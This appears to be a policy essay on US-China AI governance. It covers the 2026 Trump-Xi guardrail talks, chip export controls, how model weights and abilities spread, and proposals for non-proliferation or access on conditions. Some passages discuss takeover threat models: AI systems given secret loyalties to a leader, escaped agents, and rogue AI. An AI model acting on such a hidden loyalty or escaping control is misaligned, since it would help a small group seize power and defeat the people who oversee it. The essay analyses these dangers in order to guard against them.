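- **May, Beijing.** They discussed guardrails for AI, but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.
- **September, Washington.** Their officials held an AI dialogue around the time of the visit, which Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Trump wrote publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The two governments then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs.
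- **November, Shenzhen.** Trump warned on November 19 that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails".

Trump did not say what the guardrails would be. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

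These are very different promises. A rule covering every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while a rule covering only the start of a major operation would let a general approve an attack and leave thousands of targets to software. Bessent did not explain what counted as major or how either government would check on the other. China's record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs observes, adds little detail.

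The agreement is therefore best understood as a shared statement of intent. It covers more than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. The channel for incidents may be more useful, because it gives officials someone to call when an escaped agent causes damage in the other country, and it can work even if neither side trusts the other.

Meanwhile the competition continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

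The talks are relevant to an argument that the journalist Derek Thompson often hears from people in AI. The argument, which Thompson (2026) describes in *How China Thinks About AI*, is that America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many of the people who told Thompson this began by admitting that they were not experts on China. Their claim that China won't slow down is a prediction, and nobody has tested it because neither government has made a serious offer to slow down.

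### The record on each part of stewardship

Each government regards the other's AI as a weapon. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI "a serious and growing threat" to American security. In China, Chen Yixin wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. His April essay in *Qiushi*, summarized by Trivium China (2026), described how AI had helped choose targets and direct combat in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

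| Part of stewardship | China | United States | Does regime type help explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint in use | Hacks foreign governments and companies with AI, and buys AI for its military | Reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran | Hardly |
| Accident prevention | Weaker safeguards in the models that outsiders have tested | Better safeguards at the leading companies, but more known escapes | Partly, though being behind explains much of it |
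| Security against theft and transfer | Companies release powerful models that anyone can modify | Companies have failed to stop rivals from copying their models' abilities | Hardly |
| Treatment of the people under its power | Police buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest | Pentagon resisted a company's limit on surveillance, but called mass surveillance of Americans illegal | Yes |
| Keeping commitments | Outsiders can't check most promises | A new president dropped much of the last one's policy | In different ways for each country |

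The count of escapes almost certainly makes China look safer than it is, because California now requires companies to report serious incidents, while a Chinese laboratory might tell only its government. As with nuclear accidents, a country's political system probably predicts disclosure better than it predicts safety.

Changes of administration make American commitments on AI less reliable. Political scientists have found that democracies tend to keep to treaties they have joined, but most American promises on AI were declarations and voluntary pledges, which a new administration could abandon without breaking any law.

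### Would a Chinese-led future be worse?

The best reason to think they do is that in a democracy, people outside the government can discover a bad decision, challenge it and eventually remove whoever made it. This still happens in the United States. State legislatures passed AI laws while the White House was arguing against regulation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of the government's two actions against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation. In November voters punished the president's party in the midterm elections.

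China has nothing comparable. Xi has led the country since 2012, and the American presidency has changed hands three times in that period. In 2018 China removed its two-term limit on the presidency. If Xi made a serious mistake about AI, the officials best placed to correct him would owe him their jobs.

Advanced AI could make authoritarian rule permanent. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, warns that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence to conquer the world and control everyone inside their own borders. Conquest is doubtful if nuclear deterrence survives. Control at home is more plausible, given the evidence on facial recognition in China, and a dictatorship that no longer depended on soldiers and police might never fall. People in other countries could suffer too. Anthropic says China's exports of surveillance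 technology have already helped other autocrats stifle dissent.

There are good reasons to doubt that American checks would hold under the same strain.

Courts and elections are slow. If AI research sped up tenfold, as some researchers think it could, the four years between presidential elections would bring forty years of progress at the old pace. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, and judges were still considering the consequences in late November. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court did when it upheld the Pentagon's other action against the company.

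Voters can't object to what they don't know about, and a company or agency could keep its strongest AI model as secret as the atomic bomb was before Hiroshima. A president with an AI workforce could also do without the officials who might refuse an illegal order. And America's checks on power were never designed to protect foreigners, who can't vote in its elections and have limited rights in its courts.

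Defenders of China can add that the party might step in sooner against a rogue AI, because an American president who tried to stop a dangerous project would face lawsuits and lobbying. The *Qiushi* essay makes it a little more plausible that Xi would want to act.

But Xi could act only if his officials told him the bad news, and his security minister ranks threats to social stability above the loss of control over AI. The party's power to stop any laboratory also lets it order one to continue.

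On this evidence, a Chinese-led future would probably be worse for political freedom, and mistakes would be harder to reverse. Whether it would also bring more accidents is much less clear, since the differences in safety practice may depend more on which country is ahead than on their political systems. How much better an American-led future would be depends on whether American institutions can still restrain the people in charge when the most powerful AI systems arrive.

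### Neither government will stay the same

Both governments' positions on AI shifted noticeably in the autumn of 2026, though neither country's political system changed. Trump said that a good president was the only guardrail AI needed, then announced joint guardrails with China about ten weeks later. In China, an official essay on AI's dangers left out extinction, but another warned of it about nine weeks later.

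The understanding between them is also unusually personal. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party has just lost ground in Congress. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor.

This matters for any policy meant to secure one country's lead in AI. Anthropic sets its two scenarios in 2028, when Americans will choose a new president. The chip controls that the United States adopts now may determine how much power that president inherits, and nobody yet knows who it will be.

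## What should decide who gets chips, models and weights?

American rules on AI chips sort buyers mainly by country. A company based in China needs permission that a company based in France does not, whatever either plans to do with the chips. Such a rule helps only if a buyer's country predicts how the buyer will behave and the buyer can't easily get the same technology another way.

### How AI spreads

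Frontier AI can spread through at least five channels, which differ in whether the supplier can later change its mind.

| Channel | What the recipient gets | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | The means to train and run models | Not easily, but chips go out of date within a few years, and the supplier can refuse to sell more |
| Cloud access | Rented computing power, or the use of a model over the internet | Yes, almost at once |
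| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities | No |
| Theft | A copy of the weights | No |
| Open-weight release | The weights, for anyone who wants them | No |

Smuggling weakens the limits on chip sales. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips without breaking American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models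 this way in Southeast Asian data centers.

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. American companies can close the fraudulent accounts they detect, but they can't stop selling their models' outputs without giving up their business.

Weights are the easiest of the three to move. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they would fit on a portable hard drive. They are also hard to protect. The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had yet reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a foreign intelligence service would take the fourth or fifth.

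### The Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to control all this was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule put the world's countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions, as could companies based there.
- Most other countries could buy limited numbers, and more if the buyers met security conditions.
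- China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed largely cut off.

Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the tiers, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the number of allies. The U.S. government also tried to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not open-weight ones. It warned cloud companies that a foreign customer who trained a model on their chips might be planning to take the weights abroad.

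Political systems did not determine the tiers. India, Israel and Poland, which all elect their governments, were in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Access for buyers in that tier depended partly on their conduct. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule promised access to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

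Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. In November 2026 the administration formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The rules in force

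Two newer rules now do most of the work. One, from January 2026, loosened the limits on selling chips to China. Before it, officials presumed that they would refuse a license for Nvidia's H200 or similar chips. They now decide case by case, under conditions set out in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026):

- The sales must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.
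- An independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as described.
- The buyer must secure its site and screen its own customers.
- The seller must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

The last two conditions come closest to judging the buyer by its conduct, but none of the four covers whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities or reports accidents. Under the rule, officials still refuse chips by default for a Chinese company's data center in another country, so the same company might, oddly, get H200s for Shanghai but not for Kuala Lumpur.

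Case-by-case decisions also depend on the people making them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of BIS pressed his staff to approve these sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them even though it still had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

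The other rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and closed much of the rental loophole. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to align the limits on remote access with those on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

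A limit of 760 chips restricts training models much more than running them. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a copy of the finished model can run on a few. BIS counts linked data centers as one, so a Chinese company can't get around the limit by training one model across several of them. But it could still run many copies of a model in separate, smaller data centers.

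The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". That reason concerns conduct, and the rule applies to democracies as well as less democratic states. But companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports, so two companies with data centers in Jakarta could face different rules because of where they are headquartered.

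### A head start of three months

Open-weight models limit what any of these rules can achieve. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model.

If that gap lasts, a government that bars a foreign company from using a closed American model delays the company by about three months. After that, the company can download a model about as good without anyone checking where it is based, so rules about who may receive a model cannot work once its weights are public.

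There are two reasons not to dismiss the rules altogether. The comparison leaves out any stronger models that the leading companies have not released. A company with the weights also still needs chips to run them. A spy agency that wants one copy of a model to look for software flaws needs only a few chips, but a government that wants a million copies doing research needs far more. Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how much work a rival can do with AI than at limiting which AI abilities it has.

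The gap also depends on what companies choose to do. Moonshot could stop publishing its best models, as Anthropic says other Chinese developers seem to be doing. If American companies managed to stop rivals from distilling their models, those rivals might fall further behind.

### Counting the holders

The number of actors who hold frontier AI can matter more than their character, although arguments about who should hold it tend to focus on character. Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. With n holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

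| Number of holders | Chance of a disaster with a 1% risk each | Chance with a 0.5% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 9 (as many as there are nuclear states) | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

The right-hand column shows the total risk if a perfect screening method halved the risk from every holder. Even then, 100 screened holders would pose far more danger than nine unscreened ones. To bring the total for 100 holders down to 9%, screening would have to cut each one's risk by a factor of about 11. No predictor of conduct, including regime type, has been shown to work nearly that well.

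Risk accumulates over years as it does over holders. If nine holders each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years is about 60% (1 − 0.99⁹⁰). Keeping the number of holders small therefore gives the world more time but does not make it safe.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. Real holders pose different levels of risk, and if a few reckless ones account for most of the danger, excluding them would help a lot. Holders can also protect each other, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone exploits them. If better defenses stopped nine in ten attempted disasters, 100 holders who would each otherwise pose a 1% yearly risk would have a combined yearly risk of about 10%, nearly the same as nine holders without those defenses.

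### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

Having more holders also means more chances for an honest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take an action without the others' agreement. The person most optimistic about the action then decides for everyone, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value.

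Suppose five companies have each built a similar model, and publishing the weights of any one of them would do more harm than good. If each company has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 companies it is 88%. This can happen even if no company is malicious or careless, so choosing only companies with good values would not solve the problem.

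Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others would do, even if they are still convinced they are right. One way is to let the majority decide. If the five companies made their mistakes independently and published only when at least three agreed, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41% to about 1%.

In practice the improvement would be smaller, because companies that read the same research and want the same customers will often make the same mistake. A majority can also block something good, and AI companies have no way to bind each other to a vote. The argument for voting is strongest for decisions that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights, because a company that waits can still publish them later.

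### The opposite danger

If more holders always meant more danger, the safest number would be one. But that one could take over. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a few people could use advanced AI to seize a country. In the past, even a dictator needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways around them:

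- A head of state or company replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader.
- Someone who helps build an AI gives it a secret loyalty, which stays in place after the army or government adopts it.
- A small group has sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

All three are easier when few people control the best systems. The authors think a coup of this kind could happen even in established democracies, where successful coups have been very rare. Nobody has yet tried one, so the argument rests on what AI might be able to do. It applies to any leader whom nobody is in a position to stop, even one who is not unusually bad.

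Amodei shares this worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and extends it to companies. He writes that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

Having more holders raises the risk of an accident but lowers the risk of a takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of an accident is 1% for each holder, and that the yearly risk of a takeover is 10% divided by the number of holders. The combined risk is then about 11% with one holder, 6% with three and 11% again with ten. Nobody knows the real figures, so this example can't be used to work out how many holders there should be, but it suggests that a policy aimed at only one of these dangers could increase the total risk.

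Separating who holds a model from who uses and inspects it would partly solve this problem. A few well-guarded companies could keep the weights while many people used the model through the cloud and auditors, courts and legislators checked what the companies and the government did with it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend something similar, with audits for secret loyalties and access for more than one part of the government. This arrangement would leave thieves fewer places to steal the weights from, without giving the people who guard them sole control of the model.

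### A lasting democratic lead

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites a study that estimates the United States would have access to about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. A long lead would let the leading side stop and fix a dangerous model without being overtaken. It would also keep the strongest surveillance tools away from a government that already uses weaker ones against its people. Forecasts based on regime type have the best evidence for this kind of surveillance.

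Amodei proposes a coalition whose members would share chips, defend each other and coordinate their safety rules. Democracies would start it, and other countries could join later if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Whether a country could stay would depend on its conduct rather than its political system.

The main objection is that a lead protects people only while the leader's own institutions work. A government two years ahead of everyone else would have the sole access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, and the rest of the world could do little to restrain it. Amodei proposes safeguards, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data. Washington has adopted neither, so other countries can't yet count on them when deciding whether to trust an American lead.

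It is also uncertain whether the United States can achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at several months or more, so it might have to grow a great deal.

### General non-proliferation

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather restrain everyone. He describes an international agreement that would cap the computing power any country could use to train a model. Governments would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and let rivals verify that they were complying. He asks governments to keep this option open, not to impose it now.

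The case for acting early is that some kinds of spread are permanent. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse and another six as difficult to reverse. The five include publishing a catastrophically dangerous model, and even just training one, because a government could never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. This argument doesn't depend on ideology. An agreement to prevent such developments would hold back American companies as much as Chinese ones, so it could appeal to governments that would never accept a permanent American lead.

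Its biggest problem is that the limits would have to keep tightening, because researchers constantly find ways to train equally good models with less computing power. The estimates Barnett cites put the yearly reduction at anything from threefold to sixtyfold. The power needed for a given ability would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years at the slowest rate and in less than two at the fastest. Inspectors who began with giant data centers would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

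Barnett's answer is to restrict some AI research as well, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. That might slow the problem, but it would give governments new powers over scientists. In an autocracy, few people could object if officials used those powers for something else.

### Wide diffusion and resilience

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the first company to reach a new AI ability spends a fortune on it, but the cost then falls so fast that keeping the ability from everyone else would take more and more intrusive controls. She recommends using the time before the ability becomes common, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it. Society could repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or improve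 its detection of outbreaks, so that the ability does less damage when it spreads.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what the models can do. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's dangers.

This approach avoids concentrating power and does not require anyone to predict who will behave well, which is a great advantage when the predictors are poor. There is some evidence that it can work. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025.

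But defenders can't always move that fast. A browser company can send users a fix overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A buffer of three or even six months would be too short to prepare hospitals for an engineered virus, so resilience also depends on policies that lengthen the buffer.

### Access with conditions

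A fourth policy would give chips to anyone who accepts certain conditions and can show they are meeting them. Belfield's proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would regulate their own AI companies, and an international agency would check whether the regulation met its standards. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

Belfield suggests building the system in steps. Each chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a registry. Inspectors would trace its ownership and carry out random audits to check that it was still where it should be. Companies would have to assess the risks of a training run before starting it, meet security standards and let outsiders test the finished model. Amodei now wants American law to require similar tests and prompt reports of serious incidents, and to let the government block a dangerous release.

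The chip industry makes this more practical than it sounds. Belfield points out that at many stages of chip production, only one to three companies in the world can make what is needed, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Buyers also have a reason to keep cooperating, because they will need new chips in a few years.

Conditional access fits the evidence better than the other policies, because it rewards the behavior people care about and gives actors of every kind a reason to improve. A serious weakness is that compliance is hard to verify. An inspector can count chips fairly easily but can't tell by looking at them what they are computing. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all sought nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty that Belfield takes as a model. An international agency would also need countries to accept its judgment, and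 neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in letting foreigners certify its laboratories.

If the United States set the conditions alone, buyers would have to trust it not to change them. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government published the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it, created a way to sell H200s to China and then restricted chip rentals. A company that spent heavily to qualify under one set of rules could have lost the benefit within a few months.

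Governments could combine these policies. Conditions work for chips and cloud access because a supplier can stop providing them. Conditions don't work for weights that someone has already published. The most dangerous weights therefore need stricter limits that apply to every developer, along with defenses in case those limits fail.

### Matching the rule to the risk

A single judgment of a buyer's character can't settle all of these questions, because different evidence predicts each part of stewardship.

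| Part of stewardship | What predicts it best, on the evidence so far | Policy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in use | Whether the actor fears retaliation, and whether anyone at home can restrain its leader | Deterrence, better ways to identify attackers, and extra caution toward personalist dictatorships |
| Accident prevention | Independent inspection, reports of near misses, and how much pressure the actor is under to catch up | Outside testing, required incident reports, and delays that apply to all competitors |
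| Security against theft and transfer | Past leaks, and how closely anyone supervises the people in charge | Security standards, mock attacks, chip registries and audits |
| Treatment of the people under its power | Regime type, especially whether courts and newspapers are free | Bans on supplying police and security agencies that use AI for repression |
| Keeping commitments | Whether outsiders can detect a breach, and whether the actor has paid a real price to keep its word before | Verification, deliveries in stages, and penalties set in advance |

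The evidence for the table's rows is uneven. Regime type is a well-supported guide to how a government treats its people. The entry on accidents is based largely on a few famous disasters, and the entry on restraint largely on evidence about nuclear weapons, which applies only partly to AI. An official using the table would still have to make many uncertain judgments, but about things an inspector can look for.

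### One buyer, judged twice

Suppose that a cloud company in a one-party state, which is not under an American arms embargo, applies to buy 5,000 H200s.

An official who judges by political system would turn down the company's request for chips, because the company could not refuse an order from the ruling party and the police might use the chips to watch dissidents. Those are good reasons to worry about how the government will treat its people. But they are much weaker evidence about whether the company will pass the chips on to someone else, which most export rules are meant to prevent.

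An official who judges by conduct sends auditors instead. They ask who the company's customers are, whether it has lost or resold equipment before, how it guards its buildings and whether it will allow surprise inspections. Say that 10% of buyers in one-party states would divert chips, compared with 4% of buyers in democracies. (These numbers are invented.) The audit catches 80% of the buyers who would divert chips, and wrongly fails 10% of honest ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that each kind of buyer would divert them:

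| Buyer's country | Before an audit | After passing | After failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-party state | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| Democracy | 4% | 0.9% | 25% |

The official learns more from the audit than from the buyer's country. A buyer that passes the audit in a one-party state is a safer customer than an unaudited buyer in a democracy. The political system still matters, because among buyers that pass, one in a one-party state is almost three times as likely to divert its chips as one in a democracy.

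That holds only if the auditors can do their job. If the government helped dishonest companies hide their customers, so that the audit caught 40% of those companies instead of 80%, the risk after passing would be about 7%, higher than that of the unchecked buyer in the democracy. Regime type therefore matters again, because a government with no free press or independent courts can deceive inspectors more easily. The official can check this directly by asking whether inspectors may arrive unannounced, choose which machines to examine and speak to employees alone.

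If the company agrees and passes, the official could license 1,000 chips and make the other 4,000 depend on a year of clean inspections. The license would also forbid the company from serving the police or security agencies. If it was found serving them anyway, it would get no more chips, and the ones it had would be out of date within a few years.
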